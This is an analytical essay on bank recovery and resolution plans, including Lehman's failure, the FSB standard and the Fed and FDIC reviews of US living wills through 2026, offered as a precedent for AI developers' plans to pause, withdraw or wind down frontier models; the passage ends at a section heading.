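# Bank recovery and resolution plans as a precedent for AI developers' pause, withdrawal and shutdown plans

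## What a bank's recovery and resolution plans contain, and what an AI version would cover

Large banks have to prepare two kinds of plan. A recovery plan describes how a bank under severe stress would restore its own strength while still in business. A resolution plan describes how the bank could fail in an orderly way if recovery does not work. Governments introduced these requirements after the 2008 financial crisis, and supervisors have reviewed and criticised the plans ever since. Companies that build the most capable AI models now face similar decisions because they may need to stop training a model, withdraw a released one from users, or close down. The banks' long and well-documented experience provides evidence on whether a company can usefully plan for such events.

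### Why Lehman's bankruptcy was disorderly

Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Fleming and Sarkar's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* counts 209 registered subsidiaries and more than 900,000 derivatives contracts (agreements whose value depends on another price, such as an interest rate). No single court had charge of the group. Ordinary US bankruptcy law applied to the parent company, a special regime to the US brokerage, other regimes to Lehman's banks and insurers, and the insolvency laws of more than eighty jurisdictions to the entities abroad.

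Lehman had made almost no preparations for bankruptcy. It was still buying back its own shares in early 2008, decided in August against hiring bankruptcy lawyers, and engaged them only on 10 September. Work on the petition began the next day. Lehman's managers avoided planning partly because they hoped for a deal with another firm, and partly because they believed that planning for bankruptcy would bring it about. That fear had some basis, because an investment bank depends on short-term loans from lenders who can withdraw at any moment, and news of a bankruptcy team might well have led them to do so. But when the law requires every large bank to plan, lenders can't take the existence of a plan as a sign that a particular bank is in trouble.

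A company that prepares properly for a US bankruptcy arrives in court with first-day motions, which ask permission to keep its accounts, cash management and clearing contracts running. Lehman filed few of them. Its derivatives made things worse, because US law exempts these contracts from the freeze that bankruptcy puts on most other claims, and many counterparties terminated theirs within weeks. Fleming and Sarkar cite an estimate that the abruptness of the filing cost the estate as much as $75 billion.

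It is debatable how much of the damage came from the lack of a plan. Fleming and Sarkar note an alternative view that the estate lost little on its derivatives, because counterparties had overstated their claims and the court later overturned some of those claims. A commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, *How Well Does Bankruptcy Work When Large Financial Firms Fail?*, found no clear evidence that bankruptcy law is insufficient for large, complex financial firms. That finding weakens the case for a special legal regime much more than the case for preparation, since an unprepared company will struggle under any regime.

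Governments decided they needed both. *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024), from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), lists problems much like Lehman's: competing insolvency proceedings, foreign supervisors holding on to local assets, the loss of staff, computer systems and contracts that daily business depends on, counterparties closing out derivatives, too little capital and cash, and too little information about how the failure would affect others. The FDIC insures US bank deposits and handles failed banks. Before 2010, it could take over an insured bank but had no power over the bank's parent company.

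A common international standard came a year after the US legislation. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, adopted twelve principles in October 2011, and the G20 governments endorsed them the following month. *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (FSB, 2024) aims to let authorities resolve a financial firm without exposing taxpayers to loss, while its vital economic functions continue. The FSB has added guidance on the principles since 2011 but has not changed their text. In January 2026 it still described them as the global standard, while planning a strategic review of its own work on crisis preparedness.

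### Recovery and resolution

A legal threshold separates the two plans. In recovery, the bank has not yet met the conditions under which an authority may take it over, and it has a reasonable prospect of surviving. In resolution, authorities manage a bank that has failed or is about to fail, so that investors bear the losses and essential services continue.

Under the FSB standard, a bank's senior managers write the recovery plan, keep it up to date and carry it out. The plan consists mainly of measures the bank could take: raising capital, suspending dividends and bonuses, selling subsidiaries, persuading creditors to swap debt for shares, and securing funding and collateral. For each measure, the managers estimate how long it would take and what could go wrong. They also test the measures against scenarios in which only their own bank is in trouble and others in which the whole market is.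 The market-wide scenarios are harsher because a bank may not find a buyer for an otherwise valuable subsidiary when several banks are selling at once. The plan also needs triggers, now usually called recovery indicators, so that managers do not delay acting. Finally, it needs a strategy for communicating with staff, markets and authorities.

A resolution plan starts from the bank's critical functions, meaning services whose sudden loss would harm the wider economy or financial stability. Processing payments is a typical example. For each function the authors ask whether to preserve it or wind it down gradually, which legal entity performs it, and what it needs from the rest of the group. They then work through the practical matters:

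- where the money to operate during resolution would come from
- how the bank would keep its access to payment and clearing systems
- how insured depositors would get their money
- what stands in the way, and who is to remove it
- how the whole process ends

Much of this work concerns operational continuity, meaning the arrangements that keep staff, systems, contracts and data available while a firm is restructured or closed. For instance, a software supplier might have the right to end its contract if the bank fails. The FSB standard calls for contracts that rule this out and that the bank can transfer to a buyer.

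Neither plan may rely on taxpayers' money. The FSB describes the plans as guidance, and the authorities remain free to choose another strategy in a crisis, as the Swiss authorities did with Credit Suisse in 2023.

### Bail-in and the single point of entry

To keep a failed bank open, an authority needs someone to absorb the bank's losses. The main method is bail-in, in which the authority writes down the bank's debt or converts it into shares, so that creditors, rather than the state, recapitalise the bank. Under the FSB standard, shareholders lose first, then holders of subordinated debt, then senior creditors. Any creditor who receives less than they would have in an ordinary liquidation has a right to compensation. To deal with counterparties ending their contracts, as Lehman's did, the standard also lets the authority suspend their termination rights for a short time, for example two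 business days.

Large banking groups consist of a parent company and many subsidiaries, which share staff, funding and computer systems. Putting each subsidiary through its own insolvency would break those links. In a single point of entry strategy, only the parent fails, while the subsidiaries that deal with customers stay open.

In an invented example, an operating bank has loans and securities worth $100 billion. It owes $85 billion to depositors and other customers and $7 billion to its parent, which also owns its $8 billion of equity. The parent raised the $15 billion it put into the bank by selling outside investors $8 billion of shares and $7 billion of bonds. The bank then loses $10 billion on its loans.

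| | Before the loss | After the loss | After resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operating bank** | | | |
| Loans and securities | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Owed to depositors and other customers | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Owed to the parent | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Equity | 8 | −2 | 5 |
| **Parent company (or its successor)** | | | |
| Value of its stake in the bank | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Owed to bondholders | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Equity | 8 | −2 | 5 |

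After the loss, the bank owes more than it owns. Converting the parent's loan of 7 into equity makes the bank solvent again. The parent now has a stake worth 5 but owes its bondholders 7, so the authority puts the parent alone into resolution. Its shareholders lose their 8. The bondholders give up their claim of 7 for shares worth 5 in the successor company, a loss of 2. These losses cover the full 10, so the depositors lose nothing. In the FDIC's version, a temporary bridge company takes ownership of the subsidiaries, and investors later exchange their claims on the failed parent for securities in the successor company or companies. The FDIC expects the process to take nine months or longer.

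If the loss is 20, the parent's investors cover only 15 and somebody else has to bear the other 5. Wilmarth argues in *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise* that losses imposed on the parent's shareholders and bondholders will not supply the resources a failing megabank needs. US regulators require the largest banks to keep a minimum amount of long-term debt for this purpose, but whether it is enough depends on the size of the loss. The FDIC acknowledged in April 2024 that nobody had yet carried out such a resolution on a global systemically important bank (one whose failure would endanger the world's financial system), so experience cannot settle the question.

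Bail-in supplies capital but not cash, so a recapitalised bank can still run out of cash if depositors withdraw money faster than it can sell assets. US law therefore allows the FDIC to draw on a temporary public credit line, which it must repay from the proceeds of the resolution or, if those fall short, through a levy on financial companies.

### Who writes the plans

In the United States, a bank writes its own resolution plan, known as a living will, under section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Resolution Plans* (2019) sets out the current requirements. They apply to the eight US global systemically important banks, which file every two years, and generally to other banking groups with at least $250 billion in assets, which file every three. They also cover foreign banks with US operations. According to the Federal Reserve's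 *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026), regulators reviewed plans submitted in 2025 by the eight largest domestic groups and 56 foreign ones.

The bank's board of directors must approve the plan before it goes to the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. A full plan contains a strategy for getting through bankruptcy, the time each step would take, the obstacles, and what the bank is doing about them. Much of the rest is an inventory, in which the bank must map its critical operations to legal entities, list its main information systems with their owners and licences, and identify the staff, premises and technology that different parts of the group share. The bank must plan for the possibility that it fails in a severe recession, and it may not rely on extraordinary government support. The two agencies can jointly find a shortcoming or, more seriously, a deficiency, which can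 lead to sanctions if the bank doesn't correct it.

The bank must identify which of its operations are critical. The Code of Federal Regulations defines these as operations whose failure or discontinuance would threaten US financial stability. The bank lists the markets it is active in, assesses how much each market matters to that stability, and then assesses how much the bank matters in each market. A large business may not be critical if its market is unimportant, because closing it may harm nobody. The agencies can add operations that the bank left out.

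The living will has to work under ordinary bankruptcy law. If ordinary bankruptcy would endanger financial stability, Title II of the same Act lets the government appoint the FDIC to take over the failed company. Two federal bodies must recommend the takeover, and the Treasury Secretary then decides in consultation with the President. The FDIC prepares its own plans for such takeovers, and the bank's living will binds neither the FDIC nor a bankruptcy court. A separate 2012 FDIC rule covers insured banks rather than their parent groups. The law firm Freshfields notes that the FDIC's proposal to overhaul that rule would not change section 165(d).

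In the European Union, by contrast, the bank draws up and maintains only its recovery plan, under Article 5 of *Directive 2014/59/EU* (2014). Article 10 assigns the resolution plan to the resolution authority, the public body with legal power to take over and restructure a failing bank. Within the EU's banking union, the ECB assesses the recovery plans of the banks it supervises and shares them with the Single Resolution Board (SRB). According to the SRB's *Resolution planning* page, the SRB and national authorities then draft a plan that identifies the bank's critical functions and addresses any obstacles to its resolution.

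The FSB standard also makes the authorities responsible for writing the resolution plan, so the American living will, which the bank writes, is the exception. A bank knows its own systems better than any official does, but it has an incentive to make its failure look easier to manage than it would be. An authority has less of that incentive but depends on the bank for most of the facts.

### Pause, withdrawal and wind-down

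An AI version of these plans would cover different events, and describing them requires a few terms. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Deployment means making a model available to users, directly or through other companies' software. Internal use means the developer runs the model for its own purposes, such as writing code or doing research. It can begin well before any release.

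In a **pause**, the developer stops training a model or using it internally, and may resume later. The nearest banking counterpart is a recovery measure, because the company stays in business and its own managers usually make the decision. Some developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set the safeguards required for particular model capabilities. A framework can include a pause threshold, a condition stated in advance under which the developer is to stop. The threshold has roughly the same role as a recovery indicator.

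In a **withdrawal**, the developer removes a released model from its users. The company may be healthy, but the withdrawal can disrupt customers who have built the model into a hospital's records system or a payments service. The banking ideas of critical functions and operational continuity are useful in planning for that disruption. However, a resolution plan exists to keep critical functions going, whereas a developer that withdraws a model because it is dangerous wants that service to stop. Bank planners seldom face this conflict. The developer's plan would have to provide a substitute, or decide which uses may continue and for how long.

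A **wind-down** permanently closes the developer or its frontier work, and is the closest match to bank resolution. Someone has to decide what happens to staff, contracts, users' data, computing equipment and the weights, which remain usable after the company has gone. A sale to a stronger competitor is often a good result for a failed bank, but it might be a bad one for a model that its developer could not make safe.

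In *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation*, the law professor Zhang argues that living wills and the Title II powers have gone unused for fifteen years because no regulator wants to discover in the middle of a panic that an untested tool does not work. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) is more favourable, and upholds the international framework on the ground that years of preparation had given the Swiss authorities a workable alternative to the merger they chose for Credit Suisse. Both accept that the Swiss authorities did not use the prepared plan, but they disagree about how much an unused plan is worth. Zhang's argument counts heavily against any AI shutdown plan that nobody has practised. If the FSB is right, a developer could still gain a good deal from preparing one, provided that the work changes what the company and its supervisors are able to do.

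## How US regulators judged the largest banks' living wills

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have reviewed living wills since 2012. They criticised all the early plans, and in 2016 they restricted one bank's growth because it had not fixed its plan. In 2026 they found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the latest plans from the eight largest US banks. Some officials regard the process as an expensive compliance exercise, while others think the threat of sanctions made banks fix real faults.

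### The legal test and the sanctions

Under section 165(d), the agencies can reject a plan that is "not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution" in bankruptcy. In a letter to Citigroup, the Federal Reserve (2024) and the FDIC defined an orderly resolution as a reorganisation or liquidation that takes a reasonable amount of time and substantially reduces the risk of serious harm to US financial stability. Reviewers therefore have to predict how the bankruptcy of a bank that is still healthy would go, and the two agencies have often disagreed.

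A rejection has legal force only if both agencies make it. The statute gives them the power to impose sanctions jointly, so either can block a sanction that the other wants. If both reject a plan, the consequences come in stages, which the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2014) set out in a client memo:

1. The bank has 90 days to submit a repaired plan, unless the agencies choose a different deadline.
2. If the bank misses the deadline, or the new plan still has the fault, the agencies may demand more capital or liquidity, or restrict the bank's growth, activities or operations.
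3. If the bank still has not repaired the plan two years after that, the agencies may order it to sell assets or operations. They must first consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of federal financial regulators.

As Cleary Gottlieb pointed out, the agencies are not required to reach a verdict. In the early years, a bank had not necessarily passed just because it had not been rejected.

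According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024), a shortcoming raises questions about a plan's feasibility, while a deficiency could undermine its feasibility and is the grade that can lead to sanctions. If one agency finds a deficiency and the other a shortcoming, the fault counts as a shortcoming under the rule, so the more lenient agency in effect decides the grade.

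### Three filings before any individual feedback

Eleven banking groups filed the first plans in July 2012, seven of them American and four foreign (Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and UBS). Wells Fargo was not yet one of the filers. The agencies had said in 2011 that they did not expect to find the first plans deficient, because they wanted to build on them in later years. In April 2013 they changed some of the assumptions banks were to use and moved the deadline for the second plans to October.

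The banks then waited until August 2014 for comments on their own plans, and by then they had filed a third set. Cleary Gottlieb thought the delay had seriously held back a process that was supposed to be a dialogue. Yet some smaller companies that filed later had already received specific questions and follow-up meetings.

The Federal Reserve's *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014) lists two serious faults that the plans shared. First, they relied on unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, counterparties, investors, clearing houses and regulators would behave. Lehman's counterparties had terminated their contracts within weeks, so a plan that assumes everyone will wait avoids the hardest part of the problem. Second, the banks had not made, or even identified, the changes to their structure and practices that an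 orderly failure would require.

The agencies told the banks to show significant progress by July 2015. They wanted simpler legal structures, a holding company suited to resolution, derivatives contracts that would delay counterparties' right to terminate, and arrangements to keep shared services running. Each bank also had to show that it could produce reliable information quickly.

The FDIC's board found that none of the eleven plans was credible, but the Federal Reserve declined to make the same finding, so the FDIC's had no legal effect, although it got most of the press coverage. Thomas Hoenig, then the FDIC's vice chairman, wrote that the plans offered "no credible or clear path through bankruptcy" without unrealistic assumptions and public support. In a separate statement, the Federal Reserve (2014) acknowledged that the agencies had not given joint guidance on the faults in the 2013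 plans, and warned that it expected to find the 2015 plans deficient if the banks did not fix those faults.

Cleary Gottlieb suggested that the split may have been about fairness, since the banks had not yet received specific criticism or a chance to respond. Hoenig rejected that defence and argued that bankruptcy law was enough guidance. His argument is reasonable for the assumptions, because a bank can recognise without a regulator's help that counterparties may leave. It is less convincing for the structural changes, because a bank could spend a great deal on a reorganisation that the agencies would then judge insufficient.

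### The April 2016 verdicts

The agencies' next findings, announced on 13 April 2016, did have legal force. They covered the plans that eight US banks had filed in July 2015, and the agencies gave five of the banks until 1 October to fix their deficiencies. The table shows the findings from the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) and the results of the follow-up review in December.

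| Bank | Federal Reserve, April 2016 | FDIC, April 2016 | Follow-up, December 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Rejected | Rejected | Repaired |
| Bank of New York Mellon | Rejected | Rejected | Repaired |
| JPMorgan Chase | Rejected | Rejected | Repaired |
| State Street | Rejected | Rejected | Repaired |
| Wells Fargo | Rejected | Rejected | One of three deficiencies repaired |
| Goldman Sachs | Not rejected | Rejected | Outside the review |
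| Morgan Stanley | Rejected | Not rejected | Outside the review |
| Citigroup | Not rejected, shortcomings | Not rejected, shortcomings | Outside the review |

Only one agency found against Goldman Sachs's plan, and only one against Morgan Stanley's, so neither bank faced the October deadline or the sanctions for missing it. Both still had to address the weaknesses that the agencies had jointly identified. The difference between a shortcoming and a deficiency could be small. The Federal Reserve later reissued Morgan Stanley's letter because a drafting error had labelled one shortcoming a deficiency, and said the correction did not affect the required fix.

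Many of the faults concerned how the parts of a banking group fit together. According to American Banker's *Cheat Sheet*, Bank of New York Mellon had planned for its main bank and its trust bank failing at the same time, but regulators were not convinced by the plan. They also criticised its handling of shared services and its unfinished work to simplify its legal structure. They questioned its liquidity plan too, but blacked out many of the details in the public letter. The Federal Reserve's summary of the findings said that, as part of the fix, the bank had to show it had a process for applying its rules on legal structure continuously, including whenever it created a new legal entity or entered a new business.

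Critics complained that the banks had not known what they had to do to pass. In April 2016, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the Federal Reserve and the FDIC for not disclosing their frameworks for assessing plans, and recommended that they publish more about them. Jonathan Gould sits on the FDIC's board and, as Comptroller of the Currency, heads the agency that supervises national banks. In *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (Gould, 2026), he went further, saying that the agencies failed more than half of the banks on expectations they had never made public.

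The agencies responded by publishing, along with the April verdicts, most of the letter to each bank, new guidance for the 2017 plans, and the Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)*, which explained how the agencies reviewed plans. The banks could use this material to prepare their next plans, but it came too late to help with the ones that had just failed.

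Gould's version is a little too strong, though. The 2014 announcement had publicly named the areas in which the banks had to improve, and the Federal Reserve later described quite specific requirements for the 2015 plans. For shared services, each plan had to include an implementation plan that the bank could act on and an analysis of how the services would continue during resolution. What the banks lacked was the pass mark. The 2014 letters had asked for "significant progress", and nobody outside the agencies could tell how much progress would be enough. (Gould also recalls that the banks skipped the 2014 round, but the Federal Reserve's statement from that August mentions 2014 plans that it was still reviewing.)

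### Wells Fargo's shared services

Wells Fargo's case shows how the sanctions work. In their April 2016 letter, the Federal Reserve (2016) and the FDIC credited the bank with several improvements, including closing many legal entities since it bought Wachovia, another large bank, in 2008. It had also joined an industry agreement whose parties accept a temporary stop on terminating derivatives contracts. But the agencies found three deficiencies, which Wells Fargo (2016) summarised when it refiled in October. They concerned the governance of its planning, its criteria for a simpler legal structure, and the operational side of the plan, including shared services.

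Shared services are functions that one part of a group performs for the others, such as running computer systems or processing payments. To keep them going during a failure, the bank must first map each service to the entity that provides it and the operations that need it.

In its October filing, Wells Fargo described a company-wide effort that it believed had cured all three deficiencies. On 13 December the Federal Reserve (2016) announced the agencies' joint finding that the bank had fixed the deficiency in governance but had not adequately fixed those in legal structure and shared services. The ABA Banking Journal reported that the agencies restricted the growth of Wells Fargo's international and nonbank businesses and gave it until the end of March to try again.

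Wells Fargo refiled in March 2017, and on 24 April the boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC voted unanimously that it had fixed the remaining faults. The law allows such restrictions only until the bank fixes the deficiencies, so they had lasted a little over four months. According to Fox Business' *Fed, FDIC Say Wells Fargo 'Remediated Deficiencies' in 2015 Living Will* (2017), the agencies' letter cited steps the bank had taken on its legal structure and changes that mapped its shared services better. The Federal Reserve (2017) said that the decision applied only to the 2015 plan and gave no assurance about the next one.

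Bank of New York Mellon's original strategy for what to do if its banks failed had operational problems, and the company dropped the strategy instead of repairing it. American Banker's *Why Wells Failed Its Second Living Will Test* reports that it switched to a single point of entry and that regulators praised the change. This was a legitimate answer because the new strategy keeps the subsidiaries open, which puts less strain on the links between them. A bank can therefore "repair" a deficiency by changing its plan or by changing the bank itself.

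### From reading plans to testing banks

Gould notes that the banks generally followed the 2016 guidance in their 2017 plans and passed. In his view they had little choice, because the agencies had told them to "satisfactorily address" a document that was supposed to be non-binding. The Federal Reserve's April 2017 announcement supports his view. In it, the Federal Reserve warned that the agencies could jointly reject a plan that did not satisfactorily address the vulnerabilities described in the guidance. The agencies did not put largely the same guidance out for public comment until 2018, and they finalised it in 2019.

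From then on the agencies found shortcomings but no joint deficiencies. The law firm Moore & Van Allen notes in *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar* (2026) that at least some of the eight largest banks had received a shortcoming in every earlier round. In December 2019 the agencies found that six of the eight, including Citigroup, had shortcomings in their ability to produce reliable data under stress. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2022) records that the other five had corrected theirs by November 2022, when Citigroup was the only bank to receive a new one, which concerned the quality and management of its data.

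Regulators were also changing how they reviewed the plans. *Living will deficiencies at Citi as regulators push more stringent approach* (2022), from the community bank trade association ICBA, reported that Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's acting chairman, expected the agencies to look more closely at banks' internal tests and to assess independently whether the banks could carry out their strategies. Tests can show whether a bank's staff and systems do what the plan promises, while a reviewer who only reads the plan can check whether it is complete and plausible.

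When the agencies reviewed Citigroup's 2023 plan, they asked the bank to simulate closing or selling its derivatives and trading positions after a failure, using inputs that differed from those in the plan. Citigroup had to do this first in a short time (the "fast run") and then again after its usual internal checks (the "slow run"). The agencies wanted to know whether the bank could quickly produce accurate figures in a crisis that differed from the scenario it had prepared for.

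Citigroup's forecasting tools could not take in updated stress scenarios and assumptions. Its data were unreliable, and the controls meant to compensate did not work well enough. As a result, the bank materially miscalculated the capital and cash it would need to carry out the resolution. The cash figure estimates how much the subsidiaries would need after the parent files for bankruptcy. In a single-point-of-entry resolution, the parent has to file while the group can still meet those needs. If the estimate is too low, the parent may file too late and the subsidiaries may run out of money.

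Citigroup did pass another test, showing that its everyday processes could handle the changes when the agencies altered the conditions in an exercise on managing collateral. So the agencies could use the tests to distinguish what the bank could do from what it could not.

Both agencies found that Citigroup had a derivatives problem. The FDIC considered it a deficiency because of its size and effects, while the Federal Reserve considered it a shortcoming, the less serious finding. Under the rule on split findings, it counted as a shortcoming. In *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill*, Hill (2024) explained that he had voted against the FDIC's majority because the underlying data problems were old, several enforcement actions already covered them, and Citigroup was partway through a multi-year programme to fix them. On that view, a deficiency would have added a penalty for a fault that supervisors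 were already dealing with.

Citigroup still had to fix the fault despite the lower grade. The bank had to send the agencies a list of actions and a timetable by 1 September 2024, then show in its 2025 plan that it had completed the work. The agencies wanted reports of internal tests and independent confirmation that the results were reliable. They warned that they could jointly reject the 2025 plan if the fix was inadequate. The shortcoming gave Citigroup until July 2025 to fix the fault, whereas a joint deficiency would have started the staged sanctions process at once.

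In 2024, regulators also found shortcomings in the plans of three other banks, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. These shortcomings all concerned derivatives. The FDIC rejected plans on its own in 2014, 2016 and 2024, each time without legal effect.

### The 2026 reviews and the proposals for change

In May 2026 the agencies found that all four banks had dealt with their derivatives weaknesses. In their letter to Citigroup, the Federal Reserve (2026) and the FDIC described the bank's new forecasting system, its central sources of data with stronger controls, and its ability to model several scenarios and adjust the assumptions. Citigroup could now model how it would unwind its positions counterparty by counterparty, which it had failed to do two years earlier. Banking Dive reported that Bank of America had improved its wind-down tool to let it use data from dates outside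 the bank's normal production process.

The evidence that Citigroup repaired the fault is less direct than the evidence that the fault existed. The agencies found the fault by running their own test, but they concluded that Citigroup had repaired it from the 2025 plan and reports by the bank's own risk managers and internal auditors. The letter does not mention repeating the fast and slow runs.

The agencies ran a new exercise in 2025, in which Citigroup had to respond to a shortage of capital and cash at its subsidiaries after the parent company had filed for bankruptcy. The bank considered selling assets faster, delaying less important payments, and borrowing from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing facility for lending to banks. The agencies concluded that Citigroup could identify a shortage and move resources to the subsidiaries that needed them.

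The data shortcoming in Citigroup's 2021 plan remains unresolved. It has the same causes as the weaknesses that led to an October 2020 enforcement order from the Federal Reserve, and the agencies do not expect it to be resolved until the bank has addressed those weaknesses. As of May 2026, three and a half years after the finding, the agencies had not sanctioned the bank under section 165(d).

The Federal Reserve reported no shortcomings or deficiencies in the eight largest banks' 2025 plans. The law firm Moore & Van Allen called this a marked departure from past practice. The agencies also gave much less direction for the next full plans, due in 2027. They asked most of the banks to keep improving their testing frameworks and contingency strategies, and to keep up with changes in markets and their own business. The firm attributed the restraint partly to the second Trump administration's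 deregulatory policy and partly to staff shortages at the agencies. The result may therefore reflect better-prepared banks, a lighter review, or both, and outsiders cannot tell which from the published letters.

Gould abstained when the FDIC's board voted on the letters (Gould 2026). He called the letters relatively benign but the process behind them "extralegal", because the agencies had again applied requirements they had created in earlier letters. In January he had proposed that banks file only every five to ten years, and that the agencies either withdraw their guidance or turn it into a proper rule. He accepted that the plans have to stay, because the statute requires them.

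Hill, by then the FDIC's chairman, was more cautious. He wrote in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* that the FDIC expected to talk to the Federal Reserve about reconsidering parts of the process. The FDIC has gone further with its separate rule for insured banks. In July 2026 it proposed to stop judging the credibility of plans filed under that rule, according to KPMG's *Resolution Submissions* (2026). Up to the May letters, the agencies had changed how they reviewed section 165(d) plans but had left the joint test and the sanctions in place.

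The latest letters came on 29 September 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations*). They covered plans that large banks outside the top eight had submitted in October 2025. The agencies still criticise individual plans in public under the lighter approach. They had doubts about whether American Express's plan was feasible, but issued no deficiency to it or to any of the other 14 (Sanneh, 2026, *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*).

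### An empty exercise or a series of forced repairs?

Gould, who drafted living wills for banks and checked their models before he became a regulator, makes the fullest case that the exercise is empty. He describes the plans as long compliance documents with endless appendices, which would be hard to use when managing a failing bank. In his experience, the estimates of capital and cash needs depend heavily on assumptions and are less rigorous than other financial models. He also points out that the authorities did not follow the prepared plans when Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse failed in 2023.

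The repeated failures are weaker evidence for this case than they seem, because the agencies kept raising the standard. They first asked for a plan, then for proof that the bank had the capabilities the plan relied on, and then for a framework to check those capabilities, an escalation Gould objects to. A bank could therefore fail in 2024 and still be much better prepared than it was in 2014.

The contrast between the 2014 and 2016 rounds suggests that the threat of sanctions helped get banks to fix their plans. In 2014 the agencies criticised every plan but made no joint finding, and in 2016 they jointly rejected five of eight. Those five banks had less than six months to fix the deficiencies, after which they could face sanctions. Four met the deadline, and Wells Fargo fixed its deficiencies within about four months of the agencies restricting its growth.

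The comparison is imperfect, though, because the banks also had much clearer instructions in 2016 than in 2014. The December review was narrower than April's, covering only the joint deficiencies. The agencies were also judging repairs they had specified themselves, so a pass showed that a bank had met their requirements, which may differ from what it would need in a real failure.

Four banks fixed their derivatives shortcomings within about two years, although no sanction was in force. This suggests that a specific finding and a firm date for the next review can be enough to get a well-defined fault fixed. Citigroup's data problem, which affects the whole bank, has lasted much longer despite the shortcoming finding and the enforcement order.

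In August 2014 the agencies told the banks to show that they could produce reliable information quickly. They found no deficiency in Citigroup's plan in the 2016 review, but identified shortcomings related to its data in 2019 and 2022. When they tested the bank on an unfamiliar scenario in the following round, it still could not produce reliable figures. This result supports Gould's low opinion of the written plans, but it counts against his scepticism about further testing, because the test showed how a known data weakness would affect the figures needed for a resolution.

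Gould's last objection is that a very large bank's failure will almost certainly not go according to plan. The agencies seem to accept this, since both the derivatives test and the 2025 exercise made Citigroup depart from the scenario it had prepared.

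## What resolution planning changed inside the banks

In the years after the first living wills, large US banks rearranged their debt, cash, contracts and staff so that a failure would do less damage, and they closed many legal entities. They remained large, and the biggest still operate through hundreds or thousands of companies. It is harder to say how much of this the plans caused, because the same banks came under new capital, liquidity and stress-testing rules at about the same time.

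### Preparing the group for the parent's failure

Most of the changes support the single point of entry strategy, in which only the parent company fails. The Office of Financial Research (2016), part of the US Treasury, found that six of the eight largest US banks used it in their 2015 plans. The strategy works only if the subsidiaries still have capital, cash, staff and customers after the parent fails.

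The capital comes from loss-absorbing debt, the parent's long-term bonds available for bail-in. An international standard for total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC) requires the largest global banks to have equity and such debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets, with a lower minimum before 2022. The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) estimated that every bank facing the 2022 minimum had reached it by June 2020. Banks must place part of this capacity in important foreign subsidiaries in advance, so that local authorities don't have to depend on the parent for help.

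The parent should have few creditors who could disrupt its resolution. US rules bar the parents of the largest banks from borrowing short-term from outsiders and from entering most derivatives contracts with them. A parent restricted in this way is called a clean holding company. If the parent traded derivatives or ran the group's computer systems, those activities would go into bankruptcy with it.

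A subsidiary that already holds enough cash does not have to wait for a transfer, and its local supervisor has less reason to trap assets in the country. But cash held in one subsidiary may be unavailable to another that needs it more. US guidance therefore asks banks to balance liquidity pre-positioned in subsidiaries against a reserve that they can send wherever a shortage appears. To do so, a bank has to estimate how much liquidity each important subsidiary would need in a resolution. Citigroup got estimates of this kind wrong when regulators tested its 2023 plan.

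Banks can protect shared services by putting staff and systems into separate service companies with their own funding. They can also write contracts, within the group and with outside suppliers, that continue after the parent fails.

Derivatives contracts often contain cross-default rights, which let a counterparty terminate because the dealer's parent has gone bankrupt, even if the dealer is still paying. Under a single point of entry strategy, these terminations could bring down the subsidiaries that are supposed to survive. The industry agreement that Wells Fargo joined and US rules adopted in 2017 both restrict cross-default rights.

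Banks can close redundant companies and match the remaining ones to business lines, so that a buyer could take over an entire business. The Financial Stability Board points out, however, that adding a clean holding company or a separate service company makes resolution easier.

Some of these changes would have come without living wills. Separate rules now require loss-absorbing debt, clean holding companies and limits on terminating derivatives. Regulators pressed for simpler legal structures, continuity of services and cash in the right subsidiaries mainly through their reviews of the plans, so those are the changes that can most plausibly be credited to planning.

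### JPMorgan Chase's new holding company

JPMorgan Chase shows how a review could lead to a change in the bank itself. In April 2016 the agencies found deficiencies in its plan, including in its liquidity arrangements. The public part of the bank's response that October described a new intermediate holding company, JPMorgan Chase Holdings LLC, which sits between the parent and most of the subsidiaries outside the main bank.

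The parent transferred most of its assets to this company and signed an agreement to support the main subsidiaries. In normal times the intermediate company passes money up to the parent, which pays its bondholders and shareholders. If capital or liquidity falls below set levels, the intermediate company stops paying the parent and keeps the money for the subsidiaries.

The agreement also addresses a legal problem. If a parent gives its subsidiaries billions of dollars just before filing for bankruptcy, its creditors could challenge the transfer by arguing that the money belonged to them. A binding agreement, backed by collateral and signed while the bank is healthy, makes that challenge harder to win. No bankruptcy court has yet ruled on such an agreement in the failure of a bank this size.

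JPMorgan also reduced its number of material entities, the subsidiaries and foreign offices that matter most to its critical operations or main businesses. It listed 24 in its 2019 plan and had cut more since 2017 than any of the other seven banks, according to Risk.net's *‘Living wills’ show some G-Sibs will be simpler to resolve*. The total for all eight banks fell only from 170 to 166.

### Fewer companies, more assets

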